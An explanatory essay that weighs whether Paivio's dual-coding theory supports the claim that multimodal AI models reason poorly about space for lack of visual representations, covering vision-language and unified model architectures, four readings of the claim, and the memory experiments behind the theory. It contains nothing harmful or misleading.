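# Dual-coding theory and the claim that multimodal AI reasons poorly about space because it lacks visual representations

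## The claim, and how multimodal models process images

According to dual-coding theory, which the psychologist Allan Paivio developed, people handle information in two linked codes, a verbal code made of words and an imagery code made of representations that resemble perception, especially visual ones. AI researchers have since applied the theory to multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, to explain why they can be strong in mathematics and programming yet make mistakes about where things are, how they move and how they would look from another side.

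A team at Tsinghua University and the technology company ByteDance set out this argument in January 2026. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, wrote that "the absence of a dedicated visual information pathway may explain" the uneven record of multimodal systems, which do very well in formal and abstract domains and fall far short of people in physical and spatial ones. The "may" is important. Wu and colleagues offer the sentence as a reason for studying models that draw, and the hypothesis they go on to test is a narrower one about drawing. Their argument has five steps:

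1. People think with two codes, verbal and imagery, which can work separately but often work together.
2. Imagery is useful. It has advantages over words in memory, and people with aphantasia, who cannot form voluntary visual images, do worse on tasks such as visual search.
3. Current multimodal models take in pictures but convert them into the internal format of a language model, and then reason mainly in words.
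4. These models excel where verbal knowledge dominates and lag far behind people on physical and spatial tasks.
5. The missing visual pathway may therefore explain the lag.

The argument moves from people in steps 1 and 2 to machines in steps 3 and 4. Wu and colleagues don't state the premise this requires, that if people use imagery for a task, a machine needs something like imagery to do it well. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, are more careful on this point. They also argue that spatial reasoning depends on fine-grained perceptual content, but they treat the human mind as the one proven example of a system with this ability and allow that other designs might work.

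AI researchers had cited Paivio's theory before Wu and colleagues did. A year earlier, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) cited it in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* to support a model that alternates between words and pictures as it reasons. In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) stressed a different part of the theory, the ability of each code to represent and infer by itself, and proposed planning in pictures alone. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) includes the theory as part of its background. *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to introduce almost the reverse question, whether a model benefits from a linguistic representation when it reasons about rotation. Dual-coding theory is evidently compatible with several designs, so it cannot establish which of them a machine needs.

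### From a picture to an answer in words

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a recent example. Suppose a user gives such a model a 512 by 512 pixel photograph of a breakfast table and asks whether the cup is to the left of the plate.

The model first cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels as its example. At that size, the photograph yields 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three for each pixel (one per colour). A simple multiplication turns each patch's numbers into a vector, a list of numbers in the format the rest of the network uses.

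An image encoder, a neural network that is usually a transformer, then processes the 1,024 vectors. Its main operation is self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches' vectors. After several rounds, the vector for a patch showing part of the cup's handle also reflects the cup around it. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on large collections of pictures paired with text.

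Projection then maps the result into the language model's vector space. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network, called the merger, that compresses each 2 by 2 block of visual features into a single visual token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. At that ratio, the image of the breakfast table goes from 1,024 patches to 256 tokens. Other models let the user choose the number of tokens. For Gemma 4, a model with downloadable weights, NVIDIA lists settings from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens and recommends the low ones for captions and the high ones for reading small text.

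The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. Position codes record where each token lay in the picture, so the layout is kept when the grid is flattened. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, which preserves low-level detail along with more abstract content. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, and at each step it can attend to all the visual tokens.

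Some models have no image encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual design with one that projects raw image patches directly into the language model, which must then learn visual representations itself. NEO-ov, the model in *From Pixels to Words* (2026), uses the second design for single images, sets of images and video.

Chen and colleagues explain that their models are trained to predict only text tokens, never parts of an image. This bears directly on the claim, because the visual tokens improve only as far as they help the model predict text.

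### What a unified model adds

A unified multimodal model (UMM) can produce images as well as text. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) divides the typical design into encoders for each kind of input, a shared network that combines the encoded inputs, and decoders that turn the result into text or images.

Wu and colleagues used a UMM named BAGEL. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), Deng, Zhu and colleagues built it with two visual encoders. One resembles a VLM's encoder and is used to understand pictures. The other is used to generate them, and it compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers from which a decoder can restore the pixels. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), the encoders are separate because understanding relies more on a picture's general meaning, while generation needs its visual detail.

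In BAGEL, one set of weights processes text and the tokens for understanding, and a second set processes the tokens for drawing. The two sets share self-attention at every layer, so each can use information from the tokens the other processes. BAGEL writes text one token at a time. It draws using rectified flow, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model can attend to the finished picture when it writes or draws next, so a drawing can serve as a step in longer reasoning.

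Other UMMs turn pictures into a sequence of discrete tokens and predict them one after another, like words. In another design, the language model sends a short coded message to a separate image generator. Deng and colleagues rejected this design because the short message can lose information, particularly in long reasoning.

A UMM also learns from different data. BAGEL's training data included 2.6 trillion tokens of captioned images for learning to generate pictures and 0.7 trillion tokens of video, compared with 0.4 trillion tokens of plain text. Deng and colleagues valued video because it shows how things persist and move over time.

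Commercial systems often use separate models to answer in text and to make pictures. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists video with sound as that model's output. Models that output only text can still draw by writing code that other software turns into a picture, as Willison (2026) describes in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*. If the software then shows the picture to the model, the model can correct it. One tool that Willison tried did not show the model the picture, and the model could not find its own visual mistakes without help.

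### Chain of thought, world models and spatial reasoning

Luo and colleagues define spatial reasoning as the ability to represent and manipulate spatial relations flexibly and in a way that carries over to new cases. Examples are mentally rotating an object and working out what a person across the room can see.

When given such a problem, a model usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its answer. A VLM writes these steps as text, while a UMM can interleave text with generated images. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the model writes a step, draws the resulting situation, and then writes the next step based on all the earlier text and drawings.

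A world model is a representation of a situation that lets a system predict unseen views or future states. Wu and colleagues assume that a situation has a true state, usually hidden, and that any picture or description of it is an observation $o$. A world model then needs two abilities. Reconstruction means predicting a new view from earlier ones, $p(o_{n+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_n)$, as when someone who has seen a stack of cubes from the front and the side imagines its back. Simulation means predicting the next observation from earlier observations and actions, $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_t)$, as when someone predicts where spilled water will run.

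Wu and colleagues combine this with chain of thought by writing each step as a pair $(r_i, o_i)$, where $r_i$ is a piece of reasoning and $o_i$ is the model's current observation of the situation. The observation may be a verbal description, such as a list of coordinates, or a generated image. It may also be absent, in which case the model has to keep track of the situation internally. Their "visual superiority hypothesis" is that generated images make a more informative and knowledge-rich world model than words do for tasks grounded in the physical world.

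Two of their theorems show when this could be so. The first shows that the error in the final answer is no greater than the errors in the reasoning steps plus the errors in the observations, so each picture drawn can introduce another error. The second limits how much explicit observations can reduce uncertainty about the next reasoning step. Under certain assumptions, the reduction cannot exceed either the information that the observations carry about the true state or the information about that state that the next step requires. A picture can therefore be more useful than a description only if the description omits something the next step needs. Two coordinates are enough to describe a counter's position on a grid, but a verbal description of a half-unfolded sheet of paper may well omit much of its outline.

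The hypothesis can be true even if the explanation in step 5 is false. Drawing might help a model even if its original mistakes had another cause, such as misreading the picture it received.

### Four readings of the missing representation

"Missing visual representation" can mean at least four things, and each predicts something different.

On the input reading, which is the most literal, the claim is that models receive no visual information. This is false of every VLM by construction, because the model computes its answer from vectors that come from the pixels, whether or not it has an image encoder. If the claim were true, replacing the photograph of the breakfast table with another could never change the answer. A VLM with an encoder also has a dedicated visual pathway in the ordinary sense. Wu and colleagues do not dispute this, since their description of VLMs begins with visual inputs.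 The dispute is about the other three readings.

On the transfer reading, visual information enters the model, but spatial detail gets lost or goes unused between the image encoder and the language model. Wu and colleagues come close to this view when they write that VLMs align visual representations with the language model's embedding space (its vector space), so reasoning stays mainly linguistic. Detail could be lost because the merger compresses the visual information, because the token budget is small, or because an encoder that learned from captions kept little of what they leave out. The language model may also give the visual tokens too little weight.

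The workspace reading concerns what a model does after it receives an image. Xu and colleagues write that models process images but "do not naturally 'think' in images". Even when a model can generate only text, its computation runs on vectors, including those of the visual tokens. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) is therefore too quick to conclude that such a model reasons only in text. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) counts changes to these internal vectors as one form of visual thinking, alongside explicit drawing and interleaved text and images. A VLM certainly cannot produce an altered picture and attend to it unless it has outside software to draw with.

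According to the knowledge reading, models reason poorly about space because of how they were trained. Wu and colleagues write that a model's understanding of the visual world remains limited under "purely verbal supervision", and that people learn much about physical interaction through perception, largely without language. A model trained only to predict words may never have learned how a shape looks after a quarter turn, even if it interprets the original picture well.

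| Reading | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The encoder's output contains a spatial fact that the model then gets wrong; a better connection to the language model removes the error | The model fails just as often when an exact verbal description replaces the picture |
| Workspace | The same model does better when it draws its intermediate steps than when it writes them; correct pictures from the experimenters also help | Correct intermediate pictures bring no gain, or models solve the same problems equally well in text |
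| Knowledge | Training to predict images or video improves spatial answers even when the model replies in text alone | Such training leaves text answers unchanged, or training on text output alone closes the gap |

The workspace and knowledge readings are hard to separate in practice because training a UMM gives it both visual knowledge and the ability to draw. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the workspace by comparing one UMM's answers with and without drawing, although drawing may help only because it gives the model access to knowledge it cannot express in words. Isolating the effect of the knowledge requires comparing a VLM and a UMM that share the same language model and both reason in text.

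## Paivio's theory of verbal and imagery codes

Paivio developed dual-coding theory in the 1960s, when most psychologists who studied human memory thought that people remember through inner speech. Behaviourists had dismissed mental images as unfit for science. Paivio set out his alternative in *Imagery and Verbal Processes* (1971) and restated it in *Mental Representations* (1986). His later version, in *Mind and Its Evolution* (2007), assumes that all knowledge comes from perceiving, acting and feeling. In this version, the mind stores knowledge in forms that keep the character of the original experience, with no neutral format underlying them. A person's knowledge of dogs, for example, consists of how dogs look, sound and feel, plus the words people use about them.

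People often summarise the theory as a contrast between the verbal and the visual. Paivio considers this imprecise, and admits to having used similar shorthand in the title of a 1978 chapter. A code, in his sense of a format in which the mind stores and handles information, does not correspond to one of the senses. A printed word is visual but belongs to the verbal code, and the wail of a siren is a sound but belongs to the imagery code. He sets out the two distinctions roughly as follows:

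| Sense or feeling | Verbal code | Imagery code |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Printed words | The look of objects |
| Hearing | Spoken words | Environmental sounds |
| Touch | Braille, handwriting | The feel of objects |
| Taste and smell | None | Remembered tastes and smells |
| Emotion | None | Felt emotions |

### Logogens and imagens

The unit of the verbal code is the logogen, a stored representation that lets a person recognise or produce a stretch of language. Paivio took the term, which means roughly "word generator", from the psychologist John Morton. A person has separate logogens for the sound of a word, its printed shape and the movements needed to say it. Most are the length of a word, but a logogen can be as short as a syllable or as long as a memorised poem. A logogen has no meaning by itself. Paivio gives the example of an actor who memorises a speech in a foreign language without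 understanding it. The actor has the logogens but lacks the links to other words and to images that would give them meaning.

The unit of the imagery code is the imagen. Imagens are nested inside one another. The running example in *A Dual Coding Perspective on Encoding Processes* (Clark and Paivio, 1987) is the imagen for a nose, which contains imagens for the nostrils and is itself part of the imagen for a face. An imagen is a dormant representation, and an image is what a person experiences when the imagen becomes active. Paivio assumed that imagens can affect behaviour without any conscious image, so the lack of conscious images in people with aphantasia does not by itself show that they lack imagens.

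Paivio thinks of imagens as copies of particular things that a person has perceived, and accepts that everyone must then have millions of them. Other theorists prefer to build images from a limited stock of features. Paivio answers that this would not reduce what the mind has to store, since it would still need a list of feature values for every familiar face and rules for combining them. However, stored copies do not explain how people imagine things they have never seen, which is important for spatial reasoning. Paivio concedes that some generative principle must be at work, but he does not say what it is.

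### Three kinds of processing

In representational processing, a word or object activates its own logogen or imagen, as when someone recognises a printed word or a face. Its ease depends mainly on familiarity. Referential processing crosses from one code to the other along referential connections, which link words to matching images. People use it to name a picture or to imagine something they have heard named. Associative processing stays within one code, leading from word to word or from image to image.

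Suppose someone hears the word "umbrella". The sound activates the logogen for the word, which is representational processing. Activity can then spread to other logogens, such as "rain" and "wet", by associative processing. It can also cross to an imagen of an umbrella by referential processing. Which umbrella the person imagines depends on past experience and context. Hearing "beach" first, for example, would favour a large striped one stuck in the sand. This image may bring to mind others, such as a wet street or the stand by the front door, and either of these may call up its own name. In the theory, each step after the first happens only with some probability.

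"Justice" activates a logogen in the same way, but children don't learn the word by seeing an object called justice. People therefore reach an image through other words, such as "court" or "judge", which do have imagens. They may picture something associated with justice, such as a judge in robes or a pair of scales, or nothing at all. Paivio analyses "religion" similarly, as a word that can lead to "church" and then to an image of one. Begg and Clark showed in 1975 that the surrounding phrase changes how easily people can form an image of a word, using pairs such as "justice of the peace" and "love of justice".

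Several measurements fit this account. Paivio and two colleagues had participants rate 925 nouns on how directly each refers to concrete objects and how easily it evokes an image, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two ratings. Clark and Paivio cite a 1915 experiment in which people took an average of 1.41 seconds to form an image of what a word named and 0.56 seconds to call up the word itself. The difference of 0.85 seconds is a rough estimate of the time it takes to go from one code to the other.

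Referential connections can also link one item to many others. In 1989 Paivio and three colleagues timed students as they named pictures and formed images from the names. Things that were quick to name were usually quick to imagine, with a correlation of 0.71. Students took longer to name a picture that had many possible names, and longer to form an image from a name that suggested many different images. This is what one would expect if the possible names or images compete.

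### Sequence and simultaneity

The two codes also organise their contents differently. The verbal code arranges its elements in sequence, which is why most people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards. The parts of a visual imagen are all available at once, so someone describing a living room from memory can begin with any piece of furniture. Paivio adds that the parts are not all accessible at once; the person still has to scan the imagined room and attend to one thing after another.

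Paivio tested the difference between the two codes with an experiment on imagined letters. Some participants pictured block capitals such as LL and counted the corners. Others pictured a printed word such as MOTHER and named its letters. Counting corners took the same time clockwise and anticlockwise, but naming the letters was much slower backwards than forwards. When participants could see the printed word, they named its letters equally fast in both directions. The difficulty therefore came from how they remembered or imagined the word, not from naming letters in an unusual order.

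The division between sequential verbal processing and simultaneous nonverbal processing is not absolute. Dancing and tying shoelaces are nonverbal but unfold in sequence, and speech requires the tongue, lips and larynx to move together. Even so, this part of the theory has the most obvious bearing on space. Five objects on a breakfast table form ten pairs, so describing how each pair is arranged takes ten clauses, while an image shows all ten relations at once. A list of coordinates is also compact, but whoever uses it has to calculate the relations.

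### Two chances to remember

Paivio assumes that the codes are functionally independent. Either can work without the other, and a memory trace in one code can survive after the matching trace in the other has gone. Suppose a person has stored something both as a word and as an image. Let $v$ be the probability of recalling it from the verbal trace and $i$ the probability of recalling it from the image. The person forgets it only if both traces fail, which happens with probability $(1-v)(1-i)$ if the failures are independent. Therefore

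$$P(\text{recall}) = 1-(1-v)(1-i) = v+i-vi.$$

If, for example, the verbal trace survives with probability $v = 0.3$ and the image trace survives independently with probability $i = 0.5$, both fail in $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ of cases, and the person recalls the item in the remaining 0.65. Paivio calls this effect additive, although 0.65 is less than the sum of 0.8, which counts twice the cases where both traces survive. If everyone who kept the word had also kept the image, the verbal trace would add nothing and recall would stay at 0.5. An experimenter who measures $v$ and $i$ separately can therefore check whether recall with both codes is closer to 0.65 or to 0.5.

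The formula applies only when the person has formed both codes. If someone who reads a word forms an image of it with probability $q$, the image contributes $qi$ instead of $i$. If $q$ is 0.1 for abstract words and 0.6 for concrete ones, predicted recall with the same made-up values is about 0.34 for abstract words and 0.51 for concrete words. With pictures, the image is there from the start, but the person may not silently name it. If they name it nine times in ten, predicted recall is about 0.64.

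The theory thus predicts that people will remember pictures better than concrete words, and concrete words better than abstract ones, but that these differences will shrink when items are presented too fast for people to name or imagine them. A concrete word should be an especially good reminder of something paired with it, because it can bring back an image of the two together. Images should not help people remember the order of a list. Paivio added the relative sizes of $v$ and $i$ to the theory only after experiments led him to conclude that an image helps memory about twice as much as a word.

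### How many codes are there?

Several critics have argued that Paivio got the number of codes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Issues in Dual Coding Theory*, Kintsch and Flanagan both thought that a theory with an imagery code should have one for each sense, and Flanagan called the result "six-code theory". Paivio replies that differences between the senses cut across the more basic division between language and everything else.

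That reply is reasonable as a definition, but Paivio's own data make it harder to defend as an empirical finding. In 1994 Thompson and Paivio found that seeing a picture of a telephone or a whistle and hearing its sound also had additive effects on recall. Sight and hearing would therefore count as two codes by the test of independence, even though both memories are nonverbal. Additivity shows that two memories are at least partly separate, but not that the main boundary in the mind lies between words and images.

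One could also argue for fewer codes. The sight and scent of an imagined rose may be aspects of a single experience, in which case one imagery system would cover all the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this possibility and a more awkward problem. Paivio describes verbal representations as memories of how words sound, look or feel to say. By that description they are images too, which makes it unclear why there should be two codes.

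Paivio answers that the connections within each code are closer than the connections between them. However, nobody seems to have shown that the word "cat" is more strongly linked to the words "fur" and "claws" than to images of cats. A better answer, offered tentatively in the same entry, is that the codes differ in how their representations stand for things. An image of the Eiffel Tower stands for what it is an image of. The imagined sound of the words "Eiffel Tower" is an image of a sound, but it normally stands for the tower. The codes therefore differ in kind even if both consist of sensory material. It also follows that information does not belong to the imagery code merely because it arrived through the eyes, since printed words arrive that way too.

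### A single code underneath

Common-code theories hold that all memories share one format. When Paivio began, the usual candidate for that format was inner speech. By the mid-1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dual Coding and Common Coding Theories of Memory*, many psychologists had replaced it with abstract "propositions". Philosophers influenced by Jerry Fodor call the same idea mentalese, a language of thought built into the brain. On this view, someone who sees a cup to the left of a plate and someone who reads about it can both store something like LEFT-OF(cup, plate).

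A theory with one format is simpler and fits the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. Paivio replied that a theory with fewer formats needs more kinds of process, so it only appears simpler. Clark and Paivio saw no need for an abstract concept of a nose in addition to the words and images, since they could explain the existing findings without one. Paivio also argued that a single-format theory gives no reason to expect people to remember a concrete word like "umbrella" better than an abstract one like "justice". A single-format theorist can answer that concrete words come with more contextual information, but Paivio reports experiments in which differences in context did not account for the effect.

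Some theorists have combined dual coding with propositions. John Anderson, for example, proposed in 1983 that the mind uses a propositional code alongside words and images. Paivio objected that such theories cannot predict when the third code will be used, so it serves mainly to explain results that the other two cannot. A different compromise avoids this objection by treating mental words and mental images as two products of an underlying mentalese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version can explain the memory findings in essentially the same way as Paivio's. The findings are therefore evidence for two systems that work separately, but they don't show what those systems are made of. Kosslyn and Pylyshyn's dispute over whether images are more like pictures or descriptions is a separate one, and some theorists have combined dual coding with the view that images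 are like descriptions.

### Why Paivio rejected the computer model

Paivio also objected that mentalese models the mind on a computer program. He described computer languages as closed systems of commands that relate only to one another and fail if any rule is broken. Such a system can model the world only if its symbols correspond exactly to the things they represent. People's words and images do not correspond exactly, because a word can evoke many images and an object many names, and the likelihood of each changes with experience and context.

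This fairly describes many rule-based programs, but it is a poor argument against computation in general. A program can store many links for each word and give each link a probability. Paivio himself mentions weather models, which run on computers and produce forecasts in percentages. The case for two codes does not depend on his view of computers, because a computer can use two formats as easily as one.

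Paivio's criticism of Latent Semantic Analysis is closer to the current debate about AI. This technique represents each word as a vector computed from how often words occur together across thousands of documents. Paivio objected that the method is entirely verbal and so cannot provide a complete theory of meaning, however well it imitates human judgements about words. The objection does not apply directly to a vision-language model, because its visual tokens come from pixels. Whether such a model's internal states count as "verbal" is a separate question.

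### What the theory says about spatial problems

Paivio's chapter on the uses of the two codes devotes nearly thirty pages to memory and about three to problem solving. He says that people can mentally rotate, resize and rearrange objects, an ability he traces to experience of seeing and handling things. When his daughter was about seven, he asked her to picture a capital N and tilt it onto its side, and she promptly said that she saw a Z. The theory explains where such a skill comes from, but it does not give the steps by which a stored N becomes an imagined Z or predict how accurate the result will be.

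The most direct link between the imagery code and space comes from experiments in which people do two tasks at once. Two verbal tasks or two visuospatial tasks interfere with each other more than a verbal task and a visuospatial task do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this evidence fits dual-coding theory well only if the imagery code mainly represents shape and spatial relations, rather than purely visual properties such as colour and brightness. Spatial imagery may therefore matter more here than object imagery.

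Paivio expects people to solve most problems with a mixture of words and images. He borrows an example from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who asked readers to imagine a cube painted red on the outside and cut into 27 equal smaller cubes, and to work out how many have three, two, one or no red faces. A person can picture the cuts and count, or reason in words that three faces meet at each corner, that a cube has eight corners, and so on. Both methods give 8, 12, 6 and 1. Skinner thought the visual method easier, but the example shows that a problem about space does not always require an image.

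In a study of navigation in Venice, Denis and colleagues gave people who did not know the city either good or poor verbal directions. Those with good directions found their way better, and participants who used visual memories of landmarks made fewer errors than those who used other strategies. Paivio takes these results as evidence that the verbal and imagery codes help each other. The landmark result is weaker evidence than the result for directions, because people who navigate well may simply be more inclined to use landmarks.

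The additivity formula also does not carry over to reasoning in several steps. In recall, a second code can only help because either trace is enough to produce the answer, but in a chain of reasoning each imagined step can also introduce an error. For example, if a person has to imagine three successive changes to an object, gets each right with an illustrative probability of 0.8, and cannot recover from a mistake, they succeed only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). To support Wu and colleagues' explanation of why multimodal models struggle with space, the theory would also need the premise that images preserve spatial information through these steps more accurately than words do.

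## Memory experiments with words, pictures and imagined pictures

Most of the evidence for dual-coding theory comes from experiments in which people study a list and then try to remember it. They remember concrete words better than abstract ones, which psychologists call the concreteness effect. They also remember pictures better than the names of the same objects, which is the picture superiority effect. Many experimenters have reproduced both effects, but they disagree about whether mental images are the cause.

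### Concrete and abstract nouns

In Paivio's early experiments, participants studied pairs of nouns, then tried to recall the second noun of each pair when given the first. In 1965 Paivio found that people did better with concrete nouns than with abstract ones, and that the concreteness of the first noun mattered more than that of the second. He explained this with the "conceptual peg" hypothesis, which holds that a concrete cue provides an image on which people can hang the other item. *Imagery and paired-associate recognition* describes an alternative from Dominowski and Gadlin, who suggested that images simply make the cues easier to tell apart.

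Concrete nouns also tend to bring more words to mind, a property known as meaningfulness. Across the 925 nouns that Paivio and his colleagues rated, meaningfulness correlated 0.72 with ease of imagining, so an experimenter who varies one usually varies the other. *A comparison of the effectiveness of word Imagery and meaningfulness* describes an attempt to separate them. The meaningfulness of a pair had no overall effect on learning, which suggests that imagery matters more, although the researchers wanted to repeat the test with more nouns.

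The time people take to form images also supports Paivio. In studies that Clark and Paivio review, people needed about 8 seconds to form an image combining two concrete nouns and about 12 seconds for two abstract ones. When pairs appeared every 3 seconds, participants without special instructions reported using images for 18% of concrete pairs and 6% of abstract pairs. In a different study, which allowed 10 seconds, the figures were 62% and 26%. The memory advantage of concrete words also grows with study time, as expected if people need that time to form images.

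Other findings fit dual-coding theory less well. Day and Bellezza (1983), in *The relation between visual imagery mediators and recall*, found that the imagery value of the separate nouns did not indicate how much imagery people experienced while learning a pair, or how accurately they recalled it. According to *Correlations between imagery and memory across stimuli and across subjects*, careful studies find no correlation between people's memory performance and their imagery ability, whether researchers ask how vivid people's images are or test how well they manipulate shapes in their heads. Dual-coding theory can accommodate this if almost everyone's images are good enough for the task, but it does mean that a more vivid image is not necessarily more useful.

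### Context as a rival explanation

Schwanenflugel and Shoben proposed that concrete words have an advantage because people can more easily think of a context for them. "Umbrella" quickly suggests rain, while "justice" turns up in so many settings that no particular one comes to mind. *The Influence of Concreteness of Concepts on the Integration of Novel Words* (Ding, Liu and Yang, 2017) explains that on this account, known as context availability, concrete and abstract words differ only in degree. People remember both through the knowledge they associate with them and don't need an image. The concreteness effect should therefore disappear if contexts come to mind equally easily for the concrete and abstract words in an experiment.

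According to *The differential illusion memory for high-associated abstract concepts (DIM-HA) effect* (Marín-Gutiérrez, Díez Villoria and González Martín, 2024), Schwanenflugel and colleagues later tried this and found that the concreteness effect persisted when participants deliberately memorised the list or rated how easily they could imagine each word. It disappeared when they rated how easily a context came to mind. The effect also appeared in participants who said they had used imagery to learn the list, but not in those who hadn't.

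These results favour dual coding over context availability as an explanation of recall, because imagery still made a difference when the experimenters matched the words for context. However, Schwanenflugel and colleagues concluded that people use images as a deliberate strategy, which would mean that reading a concrete word does not automatically provide a second code.

Context and emotion seem to matter more than imageability for how quickly people recognise words. Kousta and colleagues found that people recognised abstract words faster than concrete ones once imageability and context availability were controlled for, apparently because abstract words have stronger emotional associations. In *Imaging Imageability*, Westbury, Cribben and Cummine (2016) asked 132 students to decide whether strings of letters were English words. They used a large body of text to compute how many other words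 occur in similar contexts to each word, how similar those contexts are, and how closely the word is associated with certain emotional terms. After they took these measures into account, imageability ratings explained none of the remaining variation in response times.

That finding damages dual-coding theory less than it appears to. Westbury and colleagues built both measures to predict imageability ratings as well as possible, so it is not surprising that the measures accounted for the effect of the ratings. Recognising a string of letters as a word is also much quicker than memorising a list, and leaves little time to form an image.

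Holcomb and colleagues combined the two explanations in an "extended" dual-coding theory, which gives concrete words both better verbal associations and images. Ding and colleagues tested this with invented Chinese words. Their 24 participants read short passages that implied the meaning of each word, such as "frog" or "honour". They inferred concrete and abstract meanings equally well, about 97% of the time. Ding and colleagues then recorded electrical activity in participants' brains as they saw each new word followed by a familiar one. An early response differed between related and unrelated words for both kinds of meaning, but a later response differed between the correct meaning and an unrelated word only when the meaning was concrete. The passages were equally informative, so they can't easily explain this difference. However, participants already knew the concepts and may have had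 more contextual knowledge of the concrete ones.

### Pictures and imagined pictures

Paivio explains picture superiority by arguing that people name pictures more readily than they form images from words. Clark and Paivio cite two estimates that naming a picture takes only about a quarter of a second longer than reading a word, whereas forming an image from a word takes most of a second.

Paivio and Csapo tested this explanation by controlling which codes people could form. In 1969 they presented items so quickly that participants could read the words but could not name the pictures, and the advantage of pictures in free recall (remembering items in any order) disappeared. In 1973 they used instructions instead, and did not tell participants that a memory test would follow. Some participants saw words and drew the objects or imagined drawing them, while others saw pictures and wrote or said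 their names. The two groups recalled equal amounts, according to Warren's *The effects of recall-concurrent visual-motor distraction on picture and word recall* (1977). Imagining a picture evidently helped memory about as much as seeing one, provided the person also had the word.

*The Effects of Visual Imagery on Recall Memory*, a recent student experiment, had a similar result. Participants who imagined what the words named recalled more than those who only rehearsed the words. So did participants who saw pictures alongside the words, and these two groups did not differ. Young children may rely more on seeing the picture. Clark and Paivio describe an experiment in which telling seven- and eight-year-olds to imagine two things together helped them remember pairs of pictures, but not pairs of words.

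The 1969 result does not fit perfectly with Paivio's estimate that images help memory about twice as much as words. Suppose that a verbal trace gives a 0.2 chance of recall and an image trace gives a 0.4 chance. By the additivity formula, people should recall 0.52 of the pictures they have named and 0.4 of those they have not named, which is still twice their score for words. Preventing people from naming the pictures should therefore have reduced the advantage of pictures over words, but it eliminated that advantage. Paivio could answer that such brief exposure also weakens the image, or that people struggle to report a picture they have never named.

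### Distinctiveness and access to meaning

A simpler explanation is that pictures are more distinctive. Drawings of a mug, a parrot and a tractor look far less alike than the three printed words, so the drawings could be easier to remember even without a second code. *Listening to the Picture-Superiority Effect* (2019) distinguishes this physical explanation from a conceptual one, in which pictures are more distinctive in meaning.

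Some good evidence supports physical distinctiveness as an explanation, since the advantage disappears when the pictures closely resemble one another. However, extra detail does not seem to help. Warren cites one experiment in which people recalled coloured pictures no better than black-and-white ones, and another in which they recognised photographs no better than plain line drawings of the same scenes. If distinctiveness is responsible, the advantage depends on how much the pictures differ from one another rather than on how much detail each contains.

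According to sensory-semantic theories, pictures also give more direct access to meaning. People can judge whether two pictures belong to the same category faster than they can judge two words. When participants have to think about the meaning of every item, for example to rate how pleasant it is, they recall words almost as well as pictures. This result does not rule out dual coding, because someone who rates the pleasantness of a beach may well imagine one. Pictures sometimes keep their advantage even when people have apparently not named them. This is harder for Paivio to explain, because he can then appeal only to the greater strength of the image code. Jeans (2001) considers the evidence for both dual-coding and sensory-semantic theories inconsistent.

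Dual-coding theory predicts that people will remember the sound of a whistle better than the spoken word "whistle", because the sound is nonverbal and easy to name. Crutcher and Beer found this advantage for sounds in free recall in 2011, but *Listening to the Picture-Superiority Effect* reports a failed attempt to extend it to recognition, in which people pick out the items they studied from among new ones. Pictures do have an advantage in recognition. Dual coding therefore seems likely to explain more of the picture advantage in recall, where a person has to come up with a name, while visual distinctiveness explains more of it in recognition.

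### Interference with what people see and say

Lee Brooks approached the question differently in 1968, by making people answer in ways that might compete with what they were remembering. Byrne (1972) describes the method in *Item Concreteness and Spatial Location as Sources of Conflict*, a thesis that Brooks supervised. Participants memorised the outline of a block capital F, then went round it in their minds, indicating whether or not each corner was at the very top or bottom. They did this fairly quickly when they answered aloud with "yes" or "no", but much more slowly when they had to point to a Y or an N on a sheet where the letters were staggered, so that they had to look carefully at each one.

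When participants instead remembered a sentence and classified each word by its part of speech, speaking the answers was slower than pointing to them, so pointing is not simply a slower way to answer. Brooks proposed that remembering the letter and guiding the finger used some of the same visual processes, while remembering the sentence competed with speech. Psychologists call this pattern selective interference. Salthouse (1975) reports the same pattern when people hold two sets of material in memory at once.

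An F is hard to put into words, so Byrne asked whether the same conflict would occur with things that people can easily name. Two groups of 12 students learned a list of ten nouns, including "sun", "cow" and "windmill". One group only heard the list, and the other also saw a drawing of a farm that contained all ten things. Both groups then went through the list from memory, indicating whether each thing was an animal or, on other trials, man-made.

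Students who had seen the farm took an average of 3.2 seconds longer to go through the list when they pointed than when they spoke, and all 12 were slower. Those who had only heard the words were an average of 0.15 seconds faster when they pointed. The group that had seen the farm was especially fast when speaking. When pointing, its members took about as long as the other group did with either type of answer. The image seems to have given them an advantage that they lost when they needed their eyes to point.

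In his later experiments, Byrne found that the conflict depended on whether the material had a spatial arrangement, not on whether the words were concrete. The conflict disappeared when the answer sheet had the same layout that participants had learned. These results are a problem for the claim that concrete words are easier to remember because they evoke images. Atwood reported in 1971 that a visual task interfered with memory for concrete phrases such as "nudist devouring a bird" and an auditory task with memory for abstract ones, which would support the claim, but Byrne mentions several failed attempts to replicate this.

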